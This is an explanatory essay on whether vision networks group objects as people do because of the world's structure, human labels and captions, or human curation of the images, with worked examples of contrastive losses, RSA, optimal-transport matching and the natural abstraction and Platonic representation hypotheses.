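# Do machine categories resemble human ones because of human labels and captions?

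## The question, three ways of training, and three possible sources of human-likeness

Artificial neural networks that process photographs tend to group things much as people do, separating animals from vehicles and dogs from birds. Some do this without ever being given category names. DINO, an image network, is a well-known example. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into a thousand named categories, but withheld the names. They then averaged the network's output over the pictures in each category and mapped the averages. Similar species appeared close together on the map, with clusters of birds and of dogs, especially terriers.

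Caron and colleagues used the names only to draw the map and to test the network. In one test, they found the 20 training pictures that the network represented most similarly to a new picture, and predicted the new picture's name by a vote among the names of those 20. The prediction was right 74.5% of the time, and 78.3% in a version of the network that cut pictures into smaller patches. A network of the same size trained on the names reached 79.8%.

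Similar results appeared both before and after DINO. In *Object-Centric Representation Learning from Unlabeled Videos* (2016), a network trained on unlabelled video retrieved dogs in other postures when given a dog lying down, while AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet's names, retrieved two cats. That is a single picked example, but *Divide and Contrast* (2021) used networks that never saw the names to sort ImageNet into 1,000 clusters, then named each cluster after its most common category. With the best of these networks, over half of the pictures got the right name. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, found a clear reptile cluster in a network trained without names but not in the one trained with them.

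The likeness between machine and human categories might come from structure in the world that any good learner would find, from the names and captions that people attach to pictures, or from people's choice of what to photograph and collect. The answer affects what we should expect from networks that learn from cells, molecules or satellite scans, which nobody framed or described with human categories in mind. "Human-likeness" means agreement between a model's similarities or groupings and those measured in people, for instance by asking which of three pictures is the odd one out.

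### Embeddings and three ways to train them

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input. In the smaller DINO networks, the list has 384 numbers. A common measure of how similar two pictures are to the model is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Dogs near dogs" means that these cosines are high among dogs and lower between dogs and everything else. Embeddings result from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to lower a number called the loss. The families of models differ in how the loss is calculated.

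Label-supervised models predict a name that a person assigned to the picture. The network turns its embedding into a probability for every name on a fixed list, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

$$\ell_{\text{label}} = -\log p(\text{right name} \mid \text{picture})$$

A network that gives "terrier" 90% on a picture of a terrier incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 10% incurs about 2.3. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct name, so mistaking the terrier for a beagle is penalised as much as mistaking it for a lorry. The training signal therefore doesn't include the fact that terriers and beagles are both dogs. If the network still represents the two breeds as similar, resemblance among the pictures must be part of the reason, even in this family of models, where human names have the most obvious influence.

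Self-supervised models train without labels or captions, on a task made from the pictures themselves. The usual worked example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built around contrastive learning: training that pulls the embeddings of matched items together and pushes the others apart. Take a batch of N photographs. Make two altered copies ("views") of each, by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. Compute an embedding for all 2N views. For each view i, the network then has to pick out its partner j, the other view of the same photograph, from everything else in the batch:

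$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z is an embedding, sim is cosine similarity, and τ, the "temperature", is a constant that sets how heavily the loss weights views of other photographs that have similar embeddings. The loss falls when two views of the same photograph move closer together and rises when views of different photographs do. In a batch of 8,192 photographs, each view is compared with 16,382 views of other photographs. Some of these will show other dogs, so the loss pushes different terriers apart. If dogs cluster anyway, it is presumably because the features shared by two crops of one terrier, such as a wiry coat or a folded ear, also fit other terriers.

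The alterations are called augmentations, and they bring human judgement into this method because people choose which differences the network learns to ignore. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one photograph have much the same colours, so a tally of colours is enough to tell photographs apart. They conjectured that a network may take this shortcut and learn little else. When they strengthened the colour distortion, the accuracy of a simple classifier fitted on SimCLR's embeddings rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a label-supervised network fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

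DINO is self-supervised but not contrastive, so it isn't trained to push apart its outputs for different pictures. A "student" network receives large and small crops of a picture, a "teacher" network receives only the large ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from producing the same output for every picture. Other self-supervised models learn to predict the pixels in hidden patches of a picture, so self-supervised methods share little beyond the absence of labels.

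Image-text models match pictures with their captions. In CLIP, the standard example, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one network to embed pictures and another to embed text, in a shared space. A batch of N pictures and their N captions gives an N × N grid of cosines, where s_ij compares picture i with caption j. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the loss is

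$$\ell_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]$$

The first term trains the model to find the right caption for a picture, and the second trains it to find the right picture for a caption. This is SimCLR's idea with a caption replacing the second view. Captions carry information that a flat list of names lacks. For example, captions of terriers and beagles both mention dogs, leads and walks, so their text embeddings can end up close together, and training can then bring the picture embeddings closer too.

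A network can also be trained to predict captions word by word. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares two copies of one encoder, one trained on category names and the other on producing captions. It reports differences in their internal representations that classification accuracy alone does not reflect, so two networks can name things about equally well and still organise them differently.

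### Twelve photographs, two sortings

The resemblance between machine and human categories needs explaining because the same images can be grouped in many ways. For example, someone with twelve photographs, three each of dogs on grass, dogs on snow, wolves on grass and wolves on snow, could split them into two piles of six in 462 ways. Most people would probably separate the dogs from the wolves. Separating grass from snow fits the pixels just as well, and arguably better, because the background takes up more of the frame than the animal's muzzle.

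The same point holds for embeddings. Let a be +1 for a dog and −1 for a wolf, let b be +1 for grass and −1 for snow, and give each photograph the embedding (αa, βb). Two dogs on different ground are then 2β apart, and a dog and a wolf on the same ground are 2α apart. With α = 3 and β = 1 the photographs form a dog cluster and a wolf cluster, while with α = 1 and β = 3 they form a grass cluster and a snow cluster. Both embeddings record the animal and the ground in every photograph. The photographs do not determine α and β, so something in the training has to set them.

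Labels set α and β directly. Training on "dog" and "wolf" increases α, and training on "grass" and "snow" increases β. Captions set them in proportion to what people mention, which is usually the animal but sometimes the ground, as in "first snow of the year". In contrastive learning, the augmentations set them. Colour distortion weakens the cue of white against green. Pasting each animal onto a new background would teach the network to ignore the ground altogether, while painting the animal out would teach it to ignore the animal. If all the wolves had stood on snow and all the dogs on grass, sorting by animal and sorting by ground would produce the same piles, so nobody could tell from them which one the network had used.

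The example shows that pixels alone do not determine the human sorting without some further preference in the learner or some pattern in the collection. A fair objection is that twelve photographs are too few. Across a million photographs, wolves have a set of features (ears, coat, proportions, gait) that vary together and appear on every sort of ground, and a learner that has to compress its input might do best by tracking that set. Formal results bear on how far this objection can go.

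### The world, word and selection accounts

On the world account, human-likeness comes from that kind of structure in the world. Dogs resemble each other in so many correlated ways that infants, monkeys and networks all group them together, and labels only name a category that was already there.

On the word account, machine categories resemble human ones because of labels and captions. English speakers group a chihuahua with a mastiff but not quite with a wolf, and a network learns this grouping from what they wrote.

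According to the selection account, machine categories resemble human ones because people choose the data and augmentations. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that a model trained without labels still has human supervision. For example, an object sits in the middle of a picture because a photographer put it there and a dataset's maker kept the picture. In an ordinary image search, Lao found that tigers were mostly centred and in standard poses, and that cups often had the handle on the right. Lao also accepts that a network can learn from things that are not reducible to human bias, including geometry, motion and physical interaction, which leaves some room for the world account.

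DINO was trained without labels, but on images that people had collected by name. Its training set, ImageNet, is organised around WordNet, a database of English word senses, and is unusually rich in dogs: more than a hundred of its thousand categories are breeds. Words also influenced which images CLIP was trained on. Radford and colleagues gathered its 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries came largely from the vocabulary and article titles of English Wikipedia, with WordNet's entries added. Deleting CLIP's captions would therefore not remove the influence of words on the selection of its images.

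In their pure forms the accounts make different predictions about what happens when someone alters the training, or when the learner has no language.

| Account | Captions removed | Labels changed | Pictures changed | Infant or animal as learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Human-like groups survive, given enough varied pictures | Broad groups return under most labellings | Groups survive in any pictures of the same world, whoever or whatever took them | The same broad groups appear before language and in species without it |
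| Word | Likeness drops, most of all where names and looks disagree | Groups follow the new labels | Little changes if the same names go with the new pictures | Groups arrive with words, and animals lack those that only names mark |
| Selection | Groups survive, because people still chose the pictures | Little changes while the pictures and augmentations stay the same | Likeness drops with unframed, uncurated footage or with other augmentations | Groups form only so far as the learner's own looking, or a carer's showing, singles out objects |

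Removing captions can provide evidence against the word account, but it cannot decide between the world and selection accounts, because the groups should remain under both. DINO's results therefore don't favor the world account over the selection account. Only new pictures or a different kind of learner can distinguish the two, and those experiments are harder to run than deleting a column of text.

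Changing the labels is also less simple than it looks. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, kept ImageNet's pictures and the network design fixed but replaced the thousand names with between 2 and 64 broad classes. Networks trained on as few as eight classes came closer to human similarity judgements than the one trained on all thousand names. The labels clearly mattered, as the word account requires, but less detailed ones worked better. Mehta and Bonner generated the broad classes without human labelling, by dividing an existing network's embeddings along their main directions of variation. For the main results that network was AlexNet or CLIP, so human words may well have shaped the classes indirectly.

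The table has no row for a fourth possible source, the design of the network itself. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared a wide range of models with human judgements and found that architecture and size made essentially no difference, while training data and training objective made a large difference. The exception is the monkey's first visual area, where Mehta and Bonner's best match was a network that had received no training. Architecture may therefore contribute a good deal to how networks represent edges and textures, but much less to how they represent categories such as dogs and vehicles.

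Different accounts might hold at different levels of detail. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, found that contrastive models trained without words form broad groups (animals, vehicles, food) that match human ones about as well as those of label-supervised models. Matching individual objects to their human counterparts by their pattern of similarities to other objects worked above chance only for models trained on labels or captions. That would fit a world or selection account of coarse structure and a word account of fine structure, although many of the models were also trained on different pictures.

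Different accounts could also be right about different categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues could easily recover human groupings of food and animals from most networks, but had much less success with sports-related and royal objects. This is roughly what one would expect if people group some things by appearance and others by custom. A bat, a net and a pair of skates, for example, don't look much alike. Image-text models did far better than most on the sports objects, but so did one very large model trained on three billion pictures with labels and no captions. The gain may therefore come from the words paired with the pictures or from the number and variety of the pictures.

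## How likeness to human judgement is measured, and how far the measures depend on words

Much of the evidence on human-likeness comes from one collection of pictures, THINGS, and one task. According to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, the makers of THINGS started with words, sampling systematically from concrete nouns that can be pictured and that have a label in American English. This gave them 1,854 everyday concepts, such as "dog", "car", "spaghetti" and "foot", each with photographs of the object in a natural scene. The concepts belong to 27 broader categories, such as vehicles and body parts.

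### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three different objects and picks the one least like the other two. People don't rate similarity, so differences in what they mean by a phrase like "fairly similar" don't affect the results. The first release of the data held 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers, covering a small fraction of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that this was enough to fit a model that predicts answers to new triplets almost as well as is possible given how much people disagree. The model describes each object by 49 numbers, which stand for properties such as "colourful" or "animal-related". A later release has 4.7 million responses and describes each object by 66 numbers.

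To score a neural network, researchers compute the cosine between the embeddings of each pair of pictures in a triplet. The picture outside the pair with the highest cosine is the network's odd one out. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which this picture matches the person's choice, and guessing gives 33.3%.

The ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree. Almost everyone would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 15 of 25 people pick the table, a network that always gives the same answer for that triplet can agree with at most 60% of them. The dataset's creators collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 random triplets and estimated the ceiling at 67.22%. An accuracy of 50% is about halfway between guessing, which scores 33%, and the ceiling.

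Researchers also have to choose which layer of a network supplies the embedding. For label-supervised models trained on ImageNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored the last two layers and reported the better result, but they scored only one layer of each self-supervised model. In models trained with the plain label loss, the final layer consistently agreed better with people. That layer has one number for each category name, which measures how well the name fits the picture.

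### RSA and matching on four objects

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole tables of distances. The human table can come from the model fitted to odd-one-out answers, or from a multi-arrangement task, in which people move pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together. Researchers then compute a second table from a network's embeddings and correlate the two, pair by pair. For THINGS, that means about 1.7 million pairs. Four objects are enough to see how it works:

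| Pair | Distance for people | Distance for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Car and bus | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Each of the four animal-vehicle pairs | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both columns average 0.7 over the six pairs. Subtracting that average and correlating what remains gives

$$r = \frac{(-0.5)(-0.4)+(-0.3)(-0.4)+4(0.2)(0.2)}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.48}} = \frac{0.48}{0.49} \approx 0.98$$

The model looks almost perfectly human under RSA. It would also score 100% on the odd-one-out task, because in every triplet the odd one out is the lone animal or the lone vehicle. But people find a cat and a dog more alike than a car and a bus, and the model doesn't. This mismatch barely lowers the RSA correlation, most of which comes from the gap between animals and vehicles.

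Takahashi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in RSA, which tells the analysis in advance that the model's cat corresponds to the human cat. Their alternative, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, hides the names and tries to recover the correspondence from the distances alone:

$$\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here D is the human table, D′ is the model's, and Γ_ik is the share of human item i that the method assigns to model item k. The sum is small when items that are close together for people are assigned to items that are close together for the model. The matching rate is the share of items whose largest assignment goes to the right counterpart. The category matching rate is the share whose largest assignment goes to any item in the right category.

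One-to-one pairings of the four objects can be scored by adding up the squared differences between human and model distances over the six pairs of objects. The correct pairing has a total of (0.2 − 0.3)² + (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.02. Swapping the model's cat and dog gives the same total, and so does swapping its car and bus. Exchanging both animals for both vehicles also gives 0.02, because the model has a distance of 0.3 within each group. Therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pairings fit equally well, while the other 16 each have a total of 1.46. On average across the eight, one of the four objects is matched to its counterpart and two are matched to the right category. Random pairing would do as well on both measures, even though the model has sorted the objects into two perfect clusters.

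Small changes in the distances within groups have a large effect on the best pairings. If the model's distances were 0.25 for cat and dog and 0.35 for car and bus, the best pairings would match every object to the right category and, on average, half of them to the right counterpart. If the two distances were swapped, the best pairings would match the animals with the vehicles, so both rates would be zero. RSA would be above 0.99 in the first case and about 0.95 in the second.

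So a low matching rate doesn't mean that a model lacks human-like groups. Takahashi and colleagues tested for groups separately, by clustering each model's embeddings and comparing the clusters with the broad categories of THINGS, and found them in contrastive models. A perfect model may also score below 100%. Even if its table were identical to the human one above, the cat and the dog would be indistinguishable, because both are 0.9 from each vehicle.

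A random pairing of 1,854 objects gets about one right, or 0.05%. There are far too many pairings to check them all, so Takahashi and colleagues ran the search 500 times from random starting points. They reported two solutions, the one with the smallest mismatch and the one with the highest matching rate. The second is harder to interpret because selecting it requires the hidden names. It shows that the search found a good correspondence, but not that the distances alone would be enough to identify it. They accounted for this selection by using the best of 500 random plans to estimate chance.

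### Encoding scores

Studies of the brain often use a linear encoding score. Researchers show people or animals a set of pictures, record the response y at each site in the brain, and look for weights w that predict it from a network's embedding x:

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures and use them to predict the responses to the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, usually averaged over sites.

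The fitted weights make this a less strict test than RSA. RSA would clearly distinguish the two earlier embeddings of dogs and wolves, one that emphasizes the animal and one that emphasizes the ground. An encoding score might barely distinguish them, because the regression can give less weight to the ground and more to the animal in either one. A high encoding score therefore shows that a network records the information a brain area responds to, but it is weaker evidence of how the network groups things.

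Muttenthaler and colleagues allowed a similar adjustment on THINGS. They learned a linear transformation of each embedding from some of the odd-one-out answers, and agreement rose substantially when they tested it on objects they had held back. Because they fitted the transformation to human answers, the gain can't count as likeness produced by the network's own training. A network with random weights is a useful baseline here. Muttenthaler and Hebart (2021) recommend it in *THINGSvision*, a toolbox for extracting embeddings, for finding out how much resemblance comes from architecture alone.

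The regression can also start from human judgements. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* uses properties derived from behaviour to explain which categories produce the strongest responses in high-level visual cortex and in networks. A few mainly semantic properties were enough to explain the responses in cortex, but explaining those in the networks took a larger set of mostly visual properties.

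### A yardstick made from nouns

Because every object in THINGS has an everyday English name, the collection can't show how people group things that lack one, such as an unfamiliar machine part or an abstract shape. The three pictures in a triplet always have different names, so the task can't measure whether people see two chairs as more alike than a chair and a stool. The fitted properties also come from a single picture per noun. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out that if that picture showed a red apple, the properties may be wrong for a green one. The researchers therefore used CLIP to predict the 66 properties for every other picture in the collection, so anyone who scores a network against those predictions is partly comparing it with an image-text model.

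The task may also favour words. Takahashi and colleagues argue that three distinct objects push people to decide by meaning rather than appearance, which would help CLIP and label-supervised models. But people in the task see pictures, not names, and some of the properties behind their answers are visual, such as "red" and "round". The preprint of the brain study, *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, argues that the task picks up whatever minimal information separates the objects, whether that is "is an animal" or "is round". The answers therefore mix meaning and appearance, probably in proportions that vary from triplet to triplet.

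### Predicting similarity from descriptions

If human judgements of pictures are partly verbal, a program that reads only words should be able to predict them. In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) tested this on six sets of 120 photographs for which people had already rated the similarity of every pair. The simplest predictor used only whether two pictures had the same name, and it explained 31% of the variation in the ratings on average and 69% for automobiles.

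They then replaced each name with a word embedding, which places related words near each other, so that "tiger" is close to "leopard". As with the encoding score, they fitted weights to some of the human ratings and tested them on held-back pictures. The table gives the share of variation explained, alongside an earlier result for an image network tested the same way.

| Pictures | Names only | Names and written descriptions | Image network |
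|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Furniture | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Various objects | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Word embeddings of the names did much better than the image network on furniture and automobiles, and about equally well on animals and fruits. This may be because looks and names agree more closely for living things than for manufactured ones. The embeddings' advantage also depends on the fitting, since without it they explained 35% on average and the image network 37%. Word embeddings contain the distinctions people use when they judge pictures, but without fitting they don't give those distinctions the same weight as people do.

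In a much larger comparison, *Words are all you need* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) tested 611 models that don't take text as input against human captions and short tags as predictors of human judgements about pictures, emotional speech and video clips. Text predicted the judgements better than the models did for all three. Combining text with the models' embeddings worked best, but the improvement was modest, so the two share much of their information and each also has some that the other lacks. Given only the tags and a few example ratings, GPT-3, an early large language model, produced estimates that correlated at 0.62 with people's judgements of the pictures.

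For the video clips, the best method's correlation with people's similarity judgements was 0.74 using a full set of tags, 0.64 using the clips' category labels and 0.35 using a single tag. People's judgements therefore seem to match detailed descriptions better than names, which is a reason to expect captions to help a network more than labels do.

The size of the verbal part is uncertain for several reasons. All the text was English, and the participants were in the United States. The instructions for the clips and recordings directed people to compare activities or speakers' emotions, which words capture well. Many of the image models had also learned from category names, so the study did not compare words with vision alone.

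Predicting a judgement from words doesn't show that words produced it. Descriptions of two terriers are alike partly because terriers look alike, so text would predict people's judgements just as well if the world account were true. Cases where names and looks disagree are more informative. In their earlier study, Marjieh and colleagues picked out a handful of such pairs, which suggest the hypothesis that people rely on low-level visual features when objects are unfamiliar and disregard them when objects are familiar. This is what one would expect if knowing what something is changes how similar it seems to other things.

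### Categories or features?

In *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016) compared how well categories and visible features explain similarity judgements. Fifteen people described 96 pictures, listing the categories each object belonged to ("human", "mammal", "animal") and its visible features ("eye", "tail", "circular", "green"). After other people had checked them, the lists contained 114 category descriptions and 120 feature descriptions. Jozwik and colleagues fitted a weight to each description and predicted how another 16 people had arranged the pictures on a screen. Those 16 people had not been told which properties to attend to.

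The categories explained the arrangements almost completely, and significantly better than the features did. Adding the features to the categories did not significantly improve the fit. But in brain scans of inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, categories and features did about equally well. Deliberate judgements apparently contain a categorical part that this area lacks, so a network could closely resemble visual cortex and still do poorly on a similarity task.

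Suresh, Huang and colleagues, in *Categories vs Semantic Features*, seem to find the opposite. They trained two copies of AlexNet on 330,000 pictures from 86 categories, one to output the object's category and the other to output all of its semantic features. The network trained on features matched human judgements better in a three-way comparison task.

The results conflict mostly because the studies use "categories" and "features" differently. The 2016 study used nested categories, so a dog and a horse shared "mammal" and "animal", and it restricted features to what is visible. Suresh and colleagues used a flat list of categories, but their semantic features can record what animals have in common. Both results fit the view that people judge likeness by graded knowledge of what things are, which neither a bare name nor a list of visible parts captures well. Neither result separates the influence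 of words from that of pictures, because people put both the categories and the features into words.

### Tests that need fewer words

A test less dependent on words would use pictures that nobody had chosen by noun, such as random frames from ordinary footage. It would include several examples of each kind of thing, along with objects and textures that have no common name. People would respond in a way that gives naming little chance to help, and researchers would measure different sorts of similarity separately. In *The contribution of features, shape, and semantics to object similarity*, Pitchford, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2024) collected separate ratings of semantic relatedness, internal features and overall shape, using bare silhouettes for shape. They suggest that object similarity may have no definition apart from the task that measures it.

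Defenders of the existing evidence can point to tests that don't use words. In visual search, a person looks for the one different object in an array of otherwise identical ones and presses a key to show which side it is on. The search takes longer when the two kinds of object are more alike, so one divided by the response time serves as a distance between them. A half-second search gives a distance of 2, and a two-second search gives 0.5. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people did this for all 496 pairs of 32 objects. Average times from one half of the group correlated at 0.91 with those from the other, so the measure is reliable even with few people.

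Mohan and Arun (2012), in *Similarity relations in visual search predict rapid visual categorization*, measured how people categorised animals, vehicles and tools, and found that the same people's visual search times predicted their performance. At least some of what makes something easy to recognise as an animal is therefore present in a task that requires no naming. This supports the world account, but the participants were adults, and a lifetime of language may have changed what stands out to them, which is not a problem in studies of infants and monkeys.

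Search is biased too, towards appearance. The 32 objects were in greyscale, and the test could easily miss what a bat and a net have in common. The most useful comparison would test the same networks both ways. If image-text models did better on the odd-one-out task but not on search distances, their advantage would probably come from the verbal part of human judgement. If they did better on both, captions would seem to improve how a network represents appearance as well.

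## Theoretical arguments that the world does, or does not, fix the categories

A learner that has to compress a million photographs might discover the category "wolf" without human labels. Two hypotheses generalize this idea into a claim about learners and the world. Some mathematical results count against that claim, because unlabelled data fit many descriptions equally well and a learner needs a further assumption to choose among them.

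### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the premise that people thinking abstractly usually summarise whatever information about a part of the world is relevant far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds to little more than the gear's angle of rotation. Noise wipes out information about each atom's jiggling within a short distance.

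The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims. The first, about physics, is that the information about a system that matters far away is a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. The second is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide range of learners with different designs converge on roughly the same summaries. All three must hold for the world to explain why machine categories resemble human ones. If only the second were false, for example, machines might share categories with one another but still group things in ways that people find alien.

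Mathematics gives some support to the claim about physics. Let X₀ be the state of the gear, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the states of successive layers of its surroundings, each of which affects only the next. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It can't grow along such a chain:

$$I(X_0;X_1) \ge I(X_0;X_2) \ge I(X_0;X_3) \ge \dots \ge 0$$

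A sequence that never rises and never goes below zero has to level off, so layers far enough out pass on almost all the information they still carry about the gear. Observers in many places can pick up this surviving information, which is a reason to expect them to learn about the same things. But the argument doesn't limit how much survives, so experiments have to test whether the summaries have few dimensions. In an early simulation of a randomly wired network, the information shared by two distant regions of 110 variables had roughly 3 to 10 dimensions. That is encouraging, but people have no concepts for the parts of a random network, so the simulation couldn't test whether such summaries match human concepts.

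The argument has an important gap because it covers only the information a learner retains, not how the learner encodes it. The two embeddings of dogs and wolves in the earlier example carried the same information but sorted the photographs differently. Many kinds of learner could therefore retain the same far-reaching facts but group things differently.

The results also depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that physics supplies a preferred division, because causes act locally and nobody would treat five distant patches of space as one variable. But physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. That description seems reasonable, yet it doesn't divide the cloud into local patches. Much of the mathematics also concerns infinitely long chains or infinitely many variables, while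 children and networks learn from finite scenes.

Useful summaries can also blend into each other. A gear's speed and temperature both affect distant observers, but so do speed times temperature and speed squared times temperature. If learners were free to adopt any of these mixtures, they could share information without sharing concepts. Proponents expect learners to use only a few distinct summaries, but the argument about chains doesn't establish this.

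Even if it were true, a learner's interests would still affect which of the available concepts it used. An observer with no interest in the surface of the Earth would probably have no concept of a tree. Some human concepts are also more promising candidates than others, because "tree" depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" probably depends a good deal on human social instincts. The royal and sports-related objects that networks had trouble grouping seem closer to "justice" in this respect.

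### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a related idea that is easier to test, that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. By this analogy, a photograph and a caption are two shadows of the same event, and a network that learns enough from either will recover what lies behind both.

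To compare a model that reads only text with one that sees only images, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the image model supplies a list of the k pictures nearest to it. The text model does the same for the captions. The score is the overlap between the lists:

$$s_i = \frac{\left|\,N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\,\right|}{k}$$

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means three of the ten neighbours are the same. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image models, and agreement also rose with the quality of the image model. Among 78 image models, those that did well across a broad set of tasks had similar neighbours to one another for the same pictures, while weaker ones varied more.

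The agreement between text and images reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. CLIP's image networks agreed with language models more than the other image models did, and some of that agreement disappeared after further training on ImageNet's category names. So learning from captions added something that images alone had not.

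Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. First, each added task narrows the range of representations that can serve all the tasks. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which should keep them from settling on elaborate, idiosyncratic ones.

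The argument from tasks is probably the most persuasive, but it doesn't specify whose tasks matter. A representation that serves everything people ask of photographs might differ from one that serves everything a bat needs. Good performance alone also may not produce convergence. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) mathematically solves a simplified network in which perfect convergence can occur, but most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss do not have it. This suggests that something in the training process has to favour the convergent solutions.

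The Platonic hypothesis has a mathematical version too. Huh and colleagues consider a contrastive learner that treats observations made close together in time as matched and others as unmatched. They show that its best embedding makes the similarity of two observations equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when two things occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes and leads in 5%. By chance they would appear together in 0.5%. If they appear together in 4%, the PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. If teapots appear in 5% of scenes and appear with dogs in 0.5%, the PMI of dogs and teapots is zero.

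The proof then assumes that observations and events correspond one to one. Under this assumption, words and pixels would have identical patterns of co-occurrence, so a text learner and an image learner would learn identical similarities. Real captions violate the assumption because they leave out most of a scene. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and partly tested it, finding that more detailed captions brought the text and image models closer together.

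The theory does well on colour. An arrangement of colours based on which colours appear together in small photographs was much like the one people perceive, and so was the arrangement produced by language models trained on text.

### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that the original collection of 1,024 captioned pictures was too small. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles because nothing closer is available, so two models can agree even if they judge similarity differently. With millions of pictures, an image model might find cars in the same pose while a text model finds captions about the same make. Both models' neighbours would then be closer than before, but they would no longer match.

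Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for their nearest neighbours in larger collections. With DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, and OpenLlama, a language model, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

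A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so these falls need to be compared with results for models of the same kind. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collections in the same way, pairs of language models and pairs of image models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Text models also continued to agree with image models about broader neighbourhoods. Their overlap stayed about level when the list of nearest neighbours grew to cover 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 pictures out of 15 million. In the original collection, 1% is ten pictures, so the original test had been measuring coarse structure.

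A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could point out that 0.008 is still far above chance. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 15 million items would share, on average, less than a millionth of their entries. Agreement was therefore about 14 times chance in the small collection and more than 10,000 times chance in the large one. But Koepke and colleagues note that identical representations would agree at every scale. In the examples they show, most of the surviving matches were near-duplicate pictures that their filter had missed.

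They also compared text and image models on ImageNet pictures paired with long machine-written captions. The table gives the agreement between text and image models as a share of the agreement between two image models.

| Measure | What it mainly reflects | Share of image-image agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | The strongest directions of variation | 83–92% |
| RSA over all pictures | The full ordering of distances | 51–58% |
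| RSA within each category | The ordering of similar pictures | 77–85% |

The RSA correlation between text and images was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions in each embedding. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Longer captions helped only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't be the whole explanation.

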